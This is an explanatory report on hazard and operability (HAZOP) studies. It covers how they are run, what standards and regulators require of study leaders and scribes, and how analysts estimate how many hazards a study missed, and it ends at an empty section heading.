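# Facilitator competence and its effect on the quality of HAZOP studies

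## What is a HAZOP study, and what do its leader and scribe do?

In a hazard and operability (HAZOP) study, a small team of people who know a system examines its design for ways the system could depart from what its designer intended. The team works through the drawings one section at a time, using a fixed list of prompts called guide words. For each departure, they ask what could cause it, what would follow, and what safeguards already exist. The study leader, whom many companies call the "chairperson" or "facilitator", plans and runs the meetings. The scribe records what the team finds.

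The HAZOP method comes from the chemical industry, where a missed hazard can lead to a fire, an explosion or a toxic release. Engineers now also use it on railways, medical devices and software.

### Where the method came from

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a large British chemical company, developed the HAZOP method in the 1960s. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates its start to 1964, while Rausand (2005) gives 1963. According to C&I's *Safety first* (2016), a magazine history of ICI's safety work, three people met three days a week for four months, or roughly fifty days, to review the design of a new phenol plant. The technique grew out of method study, which breaks a job into steps and challenges each one. ICI had reason to try it because its new plants were growing fast and had trouble starting up. Crawley recalls one that took about three years to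 reach full capacity and another that the company abandoned within six months of first start-up.

ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a guidance page from the UK Ministry of Defence, gives a further motive. ICI had reviewed the techniques in use around the company, concluded that their quality depended too heavily on who sat on the team, and wanted a formal procedure to fix that. HAZOP was at best a partial fix, since the same page lists dependence on the leader and the team as one of its disadvantages.

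The method took about a decade to spread beyond ICI. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people, and the first course for outsiders, held soon afterwards, was full. The Chemical Industries Association published a guide in 1977, which Lihou (1990) traces to a report by Knowlton and Shipley of ICI's pharmaceuticals division. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a global standards body, published IEC 61882, a standard for all industries, in 2001. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001) reproduces that first edition word for word as a British Standard. The current edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), mostly tidies the vocabulary and adds a better example of a HAZOP study on a written procedure. Both editions record what national committees agreed was good practice, not measured results.

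### Nodes, design intent and guide words

A team cannot examine a whole plant at once, so it divides the system into nodes. A node ("part" in the standard) can be physical, such as a pipe with its pump, or logical, such as one step in a procedure. Nodes need to be small when the system is complex or dangerous, but they can be larger when it is simple, which makes the study faster.

Each node has a design intent, which is the behaviour the designer wants from it, with a specified range. Without that range, "too much" would be undefined. The team describes the intent through properties such as flow, level, temperature or composition. It then applies a guide word to a property to get a deviation, a specific departure from the intent. For example, applying MORE to level gives "level too high".

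The BSI text has seven basic guide words and four more for timing and order. The right-hand column below applies them to a pump filling a tank with solvent.

| Guide word | General meaning | Possible deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NO | None of the intent happens | No solvent reaches the tank |
| MORE | Quantity too high | Level rises above its upper limit |
| LESS | Quantity too low | Solvent arrives too slowly |
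| AS WELL AS | Something extra happens | Water arrives with the solvent |
| PART OF | Only some of the intent happens | One component of a blend is missing |
| REVERSE | The opposite happens | Solvent runs back through the pump |
| OTHER THAN | Something else happens instead | The wrong liquid arrives |
| EARLY, LATE | Wrong by the clock | The pump stops ten minutes late |
| BEFORE, AFTER | Wrong in the sequence | The pump starts before anyone opens the tank valve |

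Pairing each guide word with each property produces a grid that grows quickly. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, counts 54 possible deviations for a single task of a robot that helps patients to stand up. Many cells in such a grid describe nothing that could happen, and a sensible team skips them. Crawley remembers teams in the 1980s that applied every guide word to every property, meaningless or not, and grew so used to it that they objected when a leader left one out.

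The team can work through the grid one property at a time or one guide word at a time. In principle the results should be the same.

### One cycle: a pump overfills a tank

In this invented example, a pump moves solvent from a road tanker into a 50-cubic-metre storage tank at 500 litres per minute, the same rate as in the ship-refuelling example on ASEMS Online. A level transmitter measures how full the tank is and sends the reading to a controller, which stops the pump at 80 per cent. An alarm sounds in the control room at 90 per cent. A low wall around the tank holds spills.

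The leader chooses the node, here the line from the tanker connection to the tank, with the pump and the tank itself, and marks it on the piping and instrumentation diagram (the drawing that shows each pipe, vessel, valve and instrument). The scribe opens a worksheet and fills in its header with the node, the drawing and its revision number, the date, and who is present.

To establish the design intent, the leader asks the designer what the line is for and within what limits it should operate. The designer describes the transfer, and the leader keeps the discussion on this point until the designer gives numbers. The scribe then records them in the header as a flow of 500 litres per minute and a level between 20 and 80 per cent.

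To apply a guide word, the leader combines a property, such as level, with a guide word, such as MORE, and asks, "What could take this tank above 80 per cent?" Crawley recommends such concrete questions over reciting the guide word and property by rote. The scribe fills in the property, guide word and deviation columns.

The leader asks the team for causes. The instrument engineer says that the transmitter could stick at a low reading, so the controller would never stop the pump. An operator adds that drivers sometimes run the pump by hand to get the last of a load out of the tanker. The leader decides that the two causes need different remedies and asks the scribe to give each its own row. The team takes the transmitter first. The scribe writes "level transmitter sticks at a low reading" rather than "instrument fault", so that a later reader knows which instrument could fail and how.

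The leader asks what would happen if nothing stopped the level rising, and how soon. The tank has room for 10 cubic metres above the 80 per cent level, so it would overflow after about 20 minutes. Solvent would collect inside the wall around the tank, and its vapour could catch fire. The scribe records this sequence of events, including the time to overflow. The cause, deviation and consequence together make a scenario.

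When the team checks the safeguards, someone points to the alarm at 90 per cent. The leader asks which instrument drives it. The instrument engineer looks at the drawing and finds that it is the same transmitter whose fault overfills the tank, so the alarm would not sound. The scribe notes this beside the alarm. Under the BSI text, the team should still explore and list the hazard even where the safeguards are sound.

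The team agrees that it wants a second, separate level switch, but two engineers start to argue about which type, and the leader cuts the argument short. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), written for hazardous plants in that Australian state, state firmly that the meeting is for finding problems and that difficult solutions should be left for later. The leader names a person to take the action, then sums up for the scribe or asks someone else to. Crawley's wording for this request is "Mike, can you summarise the issue in two sentences for the scribe?"

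The finished row looks like this:

| Column | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Number | 7 |
| Property | Level in storage tank |
| Guide word | MORE |
| Deviation | Level above 80 per cent |
| Cause | Level transmitter sticks at a low reading; controller does not stop the pump |
| Consequences | Tank overflows about 20 minutes after passing 80 per cent; solvent collects inside the wall; fire if vapour ignites |
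| Safeguards | Wall holds the spill. Alarm at 90 per cent uses the same transmitter and fails with it |
| Action | Consider a separate high-level switch that stops the pump |
| Responsible | Instrument engineer, by name |

The example is deliberately ordinary, and published samples are similar to it. The BSI text includes a row for an overfilled supply tank, with a high-level alarm as the action. In the New South Wales sample, a faulty level controller causes a high level in a distillation column, and the remedy is an alarm independent of that controller.

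The team next works through the row for pumping by hand, then moves to the next guide word, and then to the next property. When no credible deviations remain, the leader marks the node as complete on the drawing and chooses another node.

The scribe records either every combination the team considers (full recording) or only the problems and their actions (recording by exception), a choice made before the first session. The New South Wales Department of Planning finds recording by exception adequate in most cases, provided that the scribe also notes the safeguards, so that nobody later removes one through ignorance. BSI treats it as a minimum to use with care, since it leaves no evidence of how thorough the team was. Anyone who later judges a study from such a record cannot tell whether a missing row means that the team found no problem or that it never considered the combination.

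### Who else is in the room

The leader and scribe supply the procedure, while the rest of the team supplies nearly all the knowledge. The designer explains the design, how a deviation could arise and how the system would respond. The user, who in a plant is usually someone from operations, explains how people run the system in practice and what a deviation would mean during a shift. The BSI text treats both viewpoints as essential. Specialists, such as an instrument engineer or a chemist, may attend only for the nodes that need them, and someone from maintenance joins when the study calls for it. In the tank example, the team learned from a user that the drivers habitually ran the pump by hand, which the drawing would never have shown.

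BSI recommends a team as small as the necessary skills allow, generally at least four people and rarely more than seven, because larger teams are slower. The New South Wales Department of Planning suggests about five to eight, including at least one member with the authority to approve costly design changes. On small studies the leader sometimes doubles as scribe, but the New South Wales guidance prefers a separate scribe. The leader in the example had to notice a shared transmitter while two other conversations were starting, which would have been harder while also taking notes.

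### The leader's three jobs

The leader's visible job is running the sessions, but the leader also prepares the study and is responsible for its record afterwards. Someone can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

The leader starts preparing by checking that the drawings are complete enough to study and has them corrected if they are not, then proposes guide words and tests them against the system. The leader also agrees on the team's membership with the project manager, plans the meetings and sends out a briefing package. Some leaders search for past accidents with similar equipment. Much of this preparation determines what the team can notice. If the drawing in the example had left out the wiring between transmitter and alarm, the question about the alarm might not have led to a finding.

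During the sessions, the leader chooses the order of work, asks the questions, decides when the team has spent enough time on a point, and watches for tiredness. Afterwards, the leader makes sure that each meeting has suitable records and that the results reach the people who need them. The team should agree on the final report, and if it cannot, the report should explain why. The leader's responsibility normally ends there. The project manager is responsible for making sure that recommended changes, such as fitting a new level switch, are carried out. Leaders do not usually have the authority to insist on them.

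The U.S. Department of Energy's *Chemical Process Hazards Analysis* (2004) gives planning estimates of the time this work takes in hazard studies of chemical processes in general. Preparation may take the leader 8 to 12 hours per drawing, and documentation typically takes another 8, so each drawing may need 16 to 20 hours of work that doesn't involve the rest of the team. Meetings typically run 4 to 6 hours a day, one to three days a week, and teams lose efficiency beyond three six-hour meetings a week. A five-hour session with six people uses 30 working hours.

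### What counts as a good study

A good HAZOP study finds real hazards, describes them well enough for someone to act on them, and takes a reasonable number of hours.

"Real" means that the scenario could happen in this system. A long worksheet is weak evidence of a good study, since different guide words often lead to the same event. For example, too much flow into a tank and too little flow out both cause a high level. The description matters because the engineer who picks up the action may not have been in the meeting. "High level, check alarm" would send that engineer to test the alarm, but the alarm works until its transmitter sticks, which the note doesn't mention. The definition includes hours because a team could nearly always find something more by meeting for another week, and tired people stop finding things.

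The BSI text states that there can be "no guarantee" that a study will identify all hazards, because a team working node by node can miss a hazard that arises from several nodes acting together, and because it considers only what appears on the drawings. Crawley describes a study that missed a fault in the drain on a refrigeration system. The drain's one-way valve had a spring too strong for the pressure behind it, so oil could never drain out. The drawing showed a one-way valve but not what kind. It would be hard to blame the leader for missing the fault, since the team did not have that information.

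However, BSI states in the same list of limitations that the success of a study "depends greatly on the ability and experience of the study leader", as well as on the team's knowledge and how its members work together. This is the committee's judgement, and the text includes no measurements to support it.

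## What do IEC 61882 and process-industry rules demand of leaders and scribes?

Under IEC 61882, a study's success depends on its leader, but the standard sets few conditions on who may lead one. Clause 4.1 of the current edition (IEC, 2016) describes a "trained and experienced study leader", preferably with a recorder to help, but does not specify how much training or what kind of experience is needed. Some regulators go further. In New South Wales, the planning authority can reject an individual leader, but the guidelines there do not state how much experience is enough.

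### What the standard asks of a leader

Under clause 4.1, the leader "has to ensure comprehensive coverage of the system under study", using logical, analytical thinking. No leader could meet this requirement literally, because what the team finds depends on what its members know. A leader can, however, make sure that the team examines every node and every sensible pairing of guide word and property.

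Two of the leader's tasks require more engineering judgement than the word "facilitator" suggests. The leader generally decides in advance which pairings of guide word and property apply, so that the team does not spend time on those that don't. The leader should also check that the design intent is accurate and correct before the study proceeds. IEC 61882 places formal verification of the intent outside the study, so the leader need not redo the designer's calculations. But if the leader in the tank example wrote down "20 to 80 per cent" without asking where those limits came from, every later question about level would rest on unchecked figures.

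If the leader chooses the pairings in advance, the team may never discuss the ones the leader left out. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), a white paper from a process-safety consultancy, describes the practice as standard in the process industries but recommends giving the team a chance to suggest more pairings. It warns that US regulators expect participants to take part in every aspect of a study and may cite a company that excludes them from choosing the pairings.

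The BSI text of the 2001 edition also has a clause on roles. Under this clause, the leader should not be closely associated with the design team, a condition that clause 4.1 lacks. The leader may also serve as recorder.

None of this helps a company decide whether a particular person is "trained and experienced". The 2016 edition of IEC 61882 defines fifteen terms, including "manager", "harm" and "control", but not "study leader", "recorder" or "competence". Someone with thirty years in the job could claim to fit the description, but so could someone with a one-day course and experience of two studies.

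### What IEC changed in 2016

IEC withdrew the 2001 edition on 10 March 2016, when the second edition replaced it. The wording of clause 4.1 on the leader's training, experience and duty of coverage did not change, but other details changed in several ways that affect leaders.

According to Primatech, the leader's duty to "conduct" the study in the 2001 list became a duty to "facilitate" it in the 2016 list. Primatech considers this more accurate because a leader's responsibilities do not necessarily include identifying hazards. The leader also becomes ultimately responsible for keeping sessions short enough, and far enough apart, for the team to stay alert. Clause 4.1 now calls for "critical" thinking in the meeting instead of "positive" thinking, which suits a leader who questions details, such as which instrument drives an alarm, better than one who focuses on keeping the team's mood positive.

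The 2016 edition also makes the manager, usually the person who starts the study, responsible for ensuring, with the leader's help, that team members have the right competencies. Only the manager is in a position to judge the leader's own competence, and the manager may never have attended a HAZOP study.

IEC also deleted the clause on audits from the 2016 edition. Under the 2001 text, a company or a regulator might audit the company's HAZOP studies and examine, among other things, the personnel. Primatech accepts that audit requirements may not belong in a guide on how to apply a method, but it maintains that companies should certainly audit their studies and notes that various jurisdictions require it. The 2016 edition does provide for the leader and a management representative, preferably the manager who started the study, to officially sign off the final report. This makes them accountable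 but gives no outsider a reason to examine the leader's performance.

These changes matter less than two sentences in the 2001 edition, one on the leader's independence and one on how greatly a study's success depends on the leader's ability and experience. Both sentences are probably still in the 2016 edition. Its contents list still has the clauses where they would belong, on limitations (5.3) and on roles and responsibilities (6.2.3), and Primatech's comparison covers changes to both subjects without mentioning a change to either sentence. But Primatech set out to describe only notable differences, so a company that wants to put the exact wording in a contract should take it from the 2016 text.

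### How binding the standard is

IEC 61882 is a guide, and like other IEC publications it has the form of recommendations. IEC does not attest that anyone conforms to its publications. Independent certification bodies do, and IEC accepts no responsibility for their work. A certificate that names IEC 61882 may therefore come from a training company or a certification body, but not from IEC. BSI also warns users in Britain that compliance with a British Standard does not by itself give immunity from legal obligations.

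A client can still make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, but this gives the client less than it might expect because the standard is worded largely with "should" and "preferably". Clause 4.1 describes the leader's training and experience as a feature of HAZOP studies, in the same tone as the statement that a study is a creative process. A client who wants a leader with, say, twenty completed studies has to write that number into the contract separately.

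### What regulators check

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule has the clearest legal force but demands the least of leaders and scribes. Rule 1910.119 requires companies that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to carry out a process hazard analysis, for which HAZOP is one accepted method. Under paragraph (e)(4), the team needs expertise in engineering and process operations, at least one employee with experience and knowledge of the particular process, and one member who knows the method of analysis being used. That member need not lead the meetings, and the paragraph does not mention a leader or a scribe. An employer could comply with a chairperson who had never seen a HAZOP study, provided someone else on the team had the necessary knowledge.

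When authorities in New South Wales approve a hazardous development on condition that the company carries out a HAZOP study, the company typically has to submit the chairperson's name to the Director General of Planning, or a nominee, for approval before the study begins. The Department of Planning's guidelines are advisory, so the legal force comes from the condition attached to the development's approval.

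The Department considers it essential that the chairperson has experience in HAZOP techniques. For batch processes, where the plant works through a timed sequence of steps, it strongly recommends someone experienced in batch studies. This is useful because a leader who has only studied continuous plants may have had little practice with guide words such as EARLY and AFTER. But the guidelines list no criteria for approving or refusing a proposed chairperson, so a company cannot tell from them how many previous studies would satisfy the Director General.

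The report written after the meetings should also give every participant's position, affiliation, qualifications and relevant experience, identify the chairperson and the secretary, and state who missed which sessions. The report is meant partly to satisfy the authority that the team was competent. The company should keep a full set of records in case the Department requests them. An official can then compare the team's qualifications and experience with its work.

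The Department insists on experience because, it says, this "will ensure" the team follows the procedure without diverging or taking short-cuts. It offers no evidence for this, and the claim is too strong, because people also learn short-cuts through experience. Crawley's teams of the 1980s had plenty of experience, and it had taught them the bad habit of objecting when a leader skipped a meaningless guide word.

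Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, focuses on the result of hazard identification. Its *Hazard identification* (2025), which covers HAZOP and other methods, lists no legal duties concerning facilitators. The law requires an operator to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident event, meaning one that could kill several people. The operator must also show, with documents, that the workforce took an effective part in preparing the safety case, the operator's written argument that its facility is safe. The operator may bring in an outside facilitator, but NOPSEMA advises it to keep ownership of the process and not hand the work over "simply to provide a result".

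The guidance says that operators should check the qualifications, training, experience and facility knowledge of the whole team as part of their own quality assurance. NOPSEMA calls independent checks prudent but does not strictly require them. Its leverage comes later, when it decides whether to accept the safety case. It warns that it is unlikely to accept one that ignores a major accident event, especially where the industry has already had related incidents. This gives operators a good reason to hire a capable facilitator, but NOPSEMA would catch a poor one only if it noticed what was missing from the safety case.

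NOPSEMA nonetheless describes much of what a capable facilitator does. Its list of pitfalls includes workshops dominated by one person or group, sessions that begin without a reminder of the scope, and newcomers who never hear the ground rules. It also advises operators to weigh a worker's contribution by technical or working knowledge, regardless of seniority. In practice the facilitator would have to act on this advice during the workshop, but NOPSEMA addresses it to the operator as a company.

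### Checking a team after the fact

Industry guidance also describes a check that can come years after the study. IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024) presents Delta HAZOP, a method for plants that already have a sound HAZOP study, developed by a working group from companies including ExxonMobil, Chevron and Woodside. The team looks for "creeping" changes, which are small alterations in equipment, staffing or operating conditions that have built up since the study. The method uses no guide words and, according to the publication itself, is not a HAZOP study as IEC defines one.

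The guide takes its team list from the 2016 standard, which starts with a study leader and a recorder. It makes the leader responsible for having access to all the information before the study starts, and for structuring the examination so that the team reviews all of it. That is a large job, since the information includes maintenance records, incident reports, changes in staffing and how often each safety device has had to act. The guide sets no training or experience requirement for the leader, but it requires the rest of the team to be very experienced with the specific unit, because only people who know a unit well will notice that it has slowly changed.

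Before relying on an earlier study, a company should ask whether that study's team had the right disciplines and enough experience. If it did not, IChemE Safety Centre warns that the team may have missed vital issues and higher risks, and a complete new study may be the better choice. A company therefore has a practical reason to record who led each study and what experience they had. But the question is about the whole team, so a reviewer could answer yes without considering the leader.

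### Independent of whom?

The documents that call for an independent leader differ on what the leader should be independent of. The 2001 edition of the standard refers to independence from the design team. The New South Wales Department of Planning refers in one place to a chairperson "independent of the operator", in another to a leader who is preferably independent of the facility, and in its list of team members simply to an independent person.

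The difference would matter for many real candidates. Suppose an engineering contractor designs a plant for a chemical company. A safety engineer from another of the chemical company's sites fits the 2001 wording, having no connection with the design team, but works for the operator and so would be excluded by the New South Wales phrase, read literally. The same reading would admit an engineer from the contractor's own design office, who does not fit the 2001 wording, though the Department surely did not intend this. Only someone from outside both companies clearly satisfies both texts, and such a person usually knows less about the plant. The Department allows for this by adding that some understanding of the design would be beneficial.

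OSHA's team paragraph contains no requirement of independence. NOPSEMA and IChemE Safety Centre set none for leaders either.

### What the scribe has to do

Nobody sets a qualification for scribes. The New South Wales Department of Planning comes closest, warning that recording software is no replacement for "an experienced chairperson and secretary", but it does not say what the secretary should be experienced in.

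The recording work has grown since the 2001 edition, in which the recorder noted hazards and operational disturbances for others to evaluate and resolve. Under the 2016 edition, the recorder notes "pertinent data" about them for risk analysis, evaluation and treatment, and a study also produces drawings marked with the number of the matching minute. In the tank example, a "7" would appear on the drawing, so that an engineer looking at the level transmitter a year later could find row 7 of the worksheet. According to Primatech, the 2016 edition also calls for a record of progress at the end of each session and a list of the guide words and properties that the team used. This list partly shows what the team considered, even where the scribe recorded only the problems.

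NOPSEMA gives the most exacting description of a good record, although it never mentions a scribe. It wants the record to include assumptions, uncertainties, points the team debated, gaps in the team's knowledge and the basis for decisions, because staff leave and memories change. It also warns against entries that are too general. For example, "corrosion" may not be enough as a cause, and the record may need to state where the corrosion could occur, in what circumstances and how fast. To produce such a record, the scribe has to recognise vague entries during the discussion and interrupt to ask for better ones, rather than type whatever people say. This takes some engineering knowledge and a leader who permits interruptions.

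### The documents side by side

The table sets out what each text requires or recommends. "None" means that it sets no condition on that point.

| Document | Legal force | Training | Experience | Independence | Scribe | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61882, 2001 edition (BSI) | Voluntary; IEC withdrew it in 2016 | Leader "trained"; no amount given | Leader "experienced"; no amount given | Leader not closely associated with the design team | Preferred, but leader may double as scribe | Company or regulator may audit |
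| IEC 61882, 2016 edition (IEC) | Voluntary | Same as 2001 | Same as 2001 | Probably same as 2001 | Preferred | Manager, with the leader's help; no audit clause |
| OSHA 1910.119(e)(4) | Binding in the US | None, but one member must know the method | One employee must have experience of the process | None | None | OSHA |
| New South Wales Department of Planning | Advisory; a condition of approval can make the study compulsory | Chairperson "qualified"; no qualification named | Essential for the chairperson; no amount given | Independent of the operator | Preferably not the chairperson | Planning authority, before and after the study |
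| NOPSEMA | Guidance on binding regulations | Operator should check the team's | Operator should check the team's | None | None, but detailed demands on the record | Operator, then NOPSEMA through the safety case |
| IChemE Safety Centre | Voluntary | None for the leader | Team very experienced with the unit; none specific to the leader | None | On the team list | Company, when it reviews an earlier study |

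All six texts call for a team that includes people who know the system. They differ more on the leader. Both editions of the standard and the New South Wales guidelines call for a leader with experience in HAZOP studies, OSHA requires only that one team member know the method, and the other two set no condition specific to the leader. No text specifies a number of training hours, an examination, a minimum number of studies led or a requalification deadline. None provides for anyone to observe leaders at work before they are trusted with a study.

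The first of two invented candidates for the tank study is the company's own process engineer. She designed the transfer line, has taken a two-day HAZOP course and has sat on six studies without leading any. In the United States she could serve as the member who knows the method, and OSHA's team paragraph would not stop her from leading as well. Under the 2001 edition, having designed the line would count against her, and it is unclear whether six studies as a participant make her "experienced". In New South Wales the Department could refuse her because she works for the operator. On an offshore platform she could lead if the operator was satisfied with her training and experience.

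The other candidate meets every condition in the table on who may lead. He is a consultant with no ties to the plant, a training certificate and two hundred completed studies, but in most of those studies he let the most senior engineer answer every question.

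## How can anyone tell how much a HAZOP study missed?

Suppose the consultant with two hundred completed studies leads the study of the solvent tank and delivers a worksheet listing 60 hazards. The team found nearly all the hazards if the system has 65, but missed most of them if it has 200. Nobody knows the total, and the worksheet would look the same in either case.

In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) describe how a Danish chemical company and the Risø National Laboratory analysed a new methanol distillation plant several times. They wanted to measure completeness, the share of the plant's risks that an analysis finds, but noted that doing so directly "to some extent begs the question", since someone would have to know all the risks already. They also distinguished the share of risks by count from the share by expected loss. A team that finds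 nine of ten sources of risk scores 90 per cent by count, but if the tenth could burn down the plant, the team has found much less than 90 per cent of the expected loss. They proposed a second measure, discrimination, which is the share of listed risks that turn out to be real, because a team can raise its completeness by listing everything that might conceivably go wrong.

They looked for what a HAZOP study had missed in three ways. They compared the study with another analysis that is complete within narrow limits, such as a list of every way an operator could get each step wrong. They also compared it with accidents at similar plants, and waited to see what went wrong at the plant itself.

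The HAZOP study of the distillation unit led to 12 changes in the design. The analysts then went through the operating procedure step by step, asking what would happen if the operator acted too early, too late or on the wrong valve, which led to 23 more changes. The HAZOP team missed much of this because the operating procedures did not exist yet when it met. A further check against a list built from about 2,000 accident histories took 20 minutes and found one more overlooked hazard.

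Shortly before start-up, someone noticed that a single failure in the controller's output circuits could open the bottom valve of the distillation kettle at any time and release boiling methanol. The HAZOP team had already found the general problem, but the action sheet was ambiguous, and partial fixes had reduced the problem without eliminating it. A comparison with operating experience can therefore count a hazard as missed when the team found it but lost track of it because of unclear records.

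### Suokas's three ratios

Jouko Suokas, a researcher at the Technical Research Centre of Finland, turned comparisons of this kind into measurements. His dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), tested HAZOP and one other method, work safety analysis. He used three ratios:

- Reliability = hazards found by one person or team ÷ all hazards found in the experiment
- Coverage = hazards found by the method ÷ all hazards found in the experiment that the method is meant to find
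- Validity = hazards in accident reports that the method found ÷ all hazards in those accident reports

Suppose, for example, that two teams study the solvent tank separately. One finds 12 hazards and the other 10, with 8 in common, for a total of 14. The first team's reliability is 12/14, or 86 per cent, and the second's is 10/14, or 71 per cent. A third group then examines the unloading procedure by another method and finds four new hazards. Two are departures from the design intent, which a HAZOP study should catch. The other two are ordinary workplace hazards, such as a driver slipping on the tanker's ladder, which it is not meant to catch. Leaving those out, coverage is 14/16, or 88 per cent. Finally, accident reports from similar tanks contain ten hazards, and the two HAZOP teams found seven of them, so validity is 70 per cent.

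Reliability is the easiest of these to measure and the easiest to misread, because two teams that find the same ten hazards and miss the same thirty each score 100 per cent. Coverage is harder to inflate because another method can add hazards that no HAZOP team thought of, but it still leaves out hazards that no method found, such as the driver on the ladder. Validity comes closest to what a plant owner cares about, but accident reports contain only what has already happened somewhere, and a new kind of plant may have no accident history.

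Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, report that Suokas found HAZOP had 89 per cent coverage and 71 per cent validity. Reliability depended on what he counted. In one of his three experiments it reached 100 per cent for hazards, but it fell as low as 50 per cent when he included the deviations that could lead to an accident and the "determining factors", meaning standing weaknesses in the system.

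The lower figure is probably more useful. In the tank example, two teams could agree on the hazard by both writing "tank overflows", even if only one noticed that the transmitter could stick and also disable the alarm. Suokas's analysts agreed much less on details like this, which an engineer needs to act on the finding.

Suokas traced many of the omissions to the way both methods search. Guide words direct a team's search, but the team must still judge which causes to pursue and when to stop, so the search is closer to a rule of thumb than to an algorithm. He presented his results only as a basis for further research, which was slow to come. *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* (1988) states that even the critics who called safety analyses incomplete had no sound basis for saying so, because few people had tested the methods. Eighteen years later, Caseley and colleagues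 knew of no further published use of Suokas's measures in industry.

### Would the methods have caught real accidents?

For *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from an accident databank called FACTS. For each event, they judged which contributing factors a HAZOP of the whole plant would have identified. They did the same for three other methods: action error analysis, failure mode and effect analysis, and the management oversight and risk tree.

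Overall validity was 0.55, so the methods would have missed nearly half of the factors behind these events. Validity was highest for physical equipment, at 0.66, and lower for human actions (0.49) and for management and information (0.33). Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the process state were the hardest to identify. These figures cover four methods, so they do not contradict the 71 per cent for HAZOP in Suokas's earlier work, but they suggest that validity depends heavily on which accidents are included in the comparison.

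No team studied these plants for the test. The evaluators already knew how each accident had happened, and once you know that a valve failed, it is easy to believe that a team would have asked about it. This would make 0.55 too high. But the events in the collection happened despite the plants' existing precautions, so they may have been harder to foresee than the average hazard. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

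### Estimating the hazards that nobody found

Accident reports can reveal hazards that a HAZOP study missed, but only after the plant has opened. Before then, analysts can use two independent searches of the same system to estimate how many hazards both missed. The technique, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists who count wild animals. They catch, tag and release some animals, then later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have tags, the biologists infer that they tagged about half of the population the first time.

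For hazards, the first team's list does the tagging. Call the unknown total N, the number the first team found N1, the number the second team found N2, and the number on both lists N12. The first team found a fraction N1/N of all the hazards. If the second team's search was independent and every hazard was equally easy to find, the first team should also have found about that same fraction of the second team's list:

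N12 / N2 = N1 / N

Rearranging gives the estimate:

N = N1 × N2 / N12

In Caseley and colleagues' example, one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 30, and 15 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 30 / 15 = 40. Together the teams have found 35 different hazards, so about five remain unfound. Each team's "efficiency" is its share of the estimated total, which is 50 per cent for the first team and 75 per cent for the second. Efficiency resembles Suokas's reliability, except that its denominator includes the estimated number of hazards nobody found.

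Under this formula, a larger overlap gives a lower estimate of missed hazards. That seems intuitively right, because if two careful teams produce almost completely different lists, there are probably many more hazards to find.

### Two contractors, one set of requirements

Few companies pay for the same study twice, but the UK Ministry of Defence sometimes does as a side effect of how it buys equipment. Caseley and colleagues report a case in which two contractors were competing to supply equipment for a land vehicle. Both worked from the same user requirements under the same safety standard, and used HAZOP together with checklists and experience from similar projects. One spent 344 hours on three tasks related to hazard identification and the other spent 350. An assessor judged the main safety engineers on both sides to be competent practitioners.

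An independent safety auditor compared the two lists of hazards halfway through the assessment phase. A second auditor, who had not seen the first one's results, compared them again at the end. At the halfway point the lists included some optional extras that the customer later abandoned, so there are two sets of figures for that date. The percentages below follow from the published counts.

| | Halfway, with extras | Halfway, without extras | End |
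| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found by contractor 1 | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Found by contractor 2 | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Found in all | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 83.6 | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Reliability, contractor 1 | 71.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| Reliability, contractor 2 | 62.5% | 58.9% | 89.1% |
| Efficiency, contractor 1 | 55.0% | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Efficiency, contractor 2 | 47.8% | 48.9% | 87.5% |

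One of these figures, contractor 1's reliability with the extras included, differs noticeably from the paper's 60.6 per cent. The contractor found 46 of 64 hazards, which is 71.9 per cent. The paper's error doesn't affect its conclusions.

At the end, the estimate is 40 × 41 / 35, or just under 47 hazards, and the contractors had found 46. Taken at face value, they had missed about one hazard between them, and each had found more than 85 per cent on its own. Caseley and colleagues consider this very encouraging and suggest that 85 or 86 per cent may be a reasonable result to expect early in a project.

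The halfway figures are a reason for more caution, because without the extras, the contractors had already listed 56 different hazards by then, more than the later estimate's total of 47. Some hazards evidently came off the lists as others were added. The designs were still changing, and the contractors may have merged some entries and dropped others. The number of hazards in a system also depends on how finely people divide them up, so N is less clearly defined than the formula suggests.

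The extras added one hazard to contractor 1's list and seven to contractor 2's, with none in common. For those eight hazards alone, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate.

The count of shared hazards also depends on the auditor, because some matches took judgement. One contractor wrote "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level", which the auditor treated as the same hazard, although the second could also mean that the noise reveals a friendly position to an enemy. One contractor listed stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, where the other listed only "human error". An auditor who accepts such matches more readily makes the overlap larger and the estimated total smaller. Since a different person did the matching each time, some of the increase from 22 shared hazards to 35 could come from the change of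 auditor. The paper's explanation, that both lists matured, is also plausible, and the two explanations can't be separated with these data.

The contractors had also designed different solutions to the same requirements, and one used more toxic materials than the other. A hazard on only one list may exist in only one design, in which case the other contractor did not miss it. Such differences reduce the overlap between the lists and raise the estimate. Some of the gaps do look like real omissions, though. One contractor had no entry for excessive vibration and the other had none for inadequate ventilation, and the Ministry told the winning contractor about some of its potential omissions.

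The contractors disagreed on the severity of 12 of the 35 hazards they both found. They were one grade apart on seven and two grades apart on three. On the other two, one contractor thought the consequences negligible and the other thought them catastrophic. The authors could explain most of the disagreements from the designs, as with the toxic materials. Still, if a study is judged by the number of hazards it found, a catastrophic hazard that the team dismissed as negligible counts as a success.

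### When some hazards are easy

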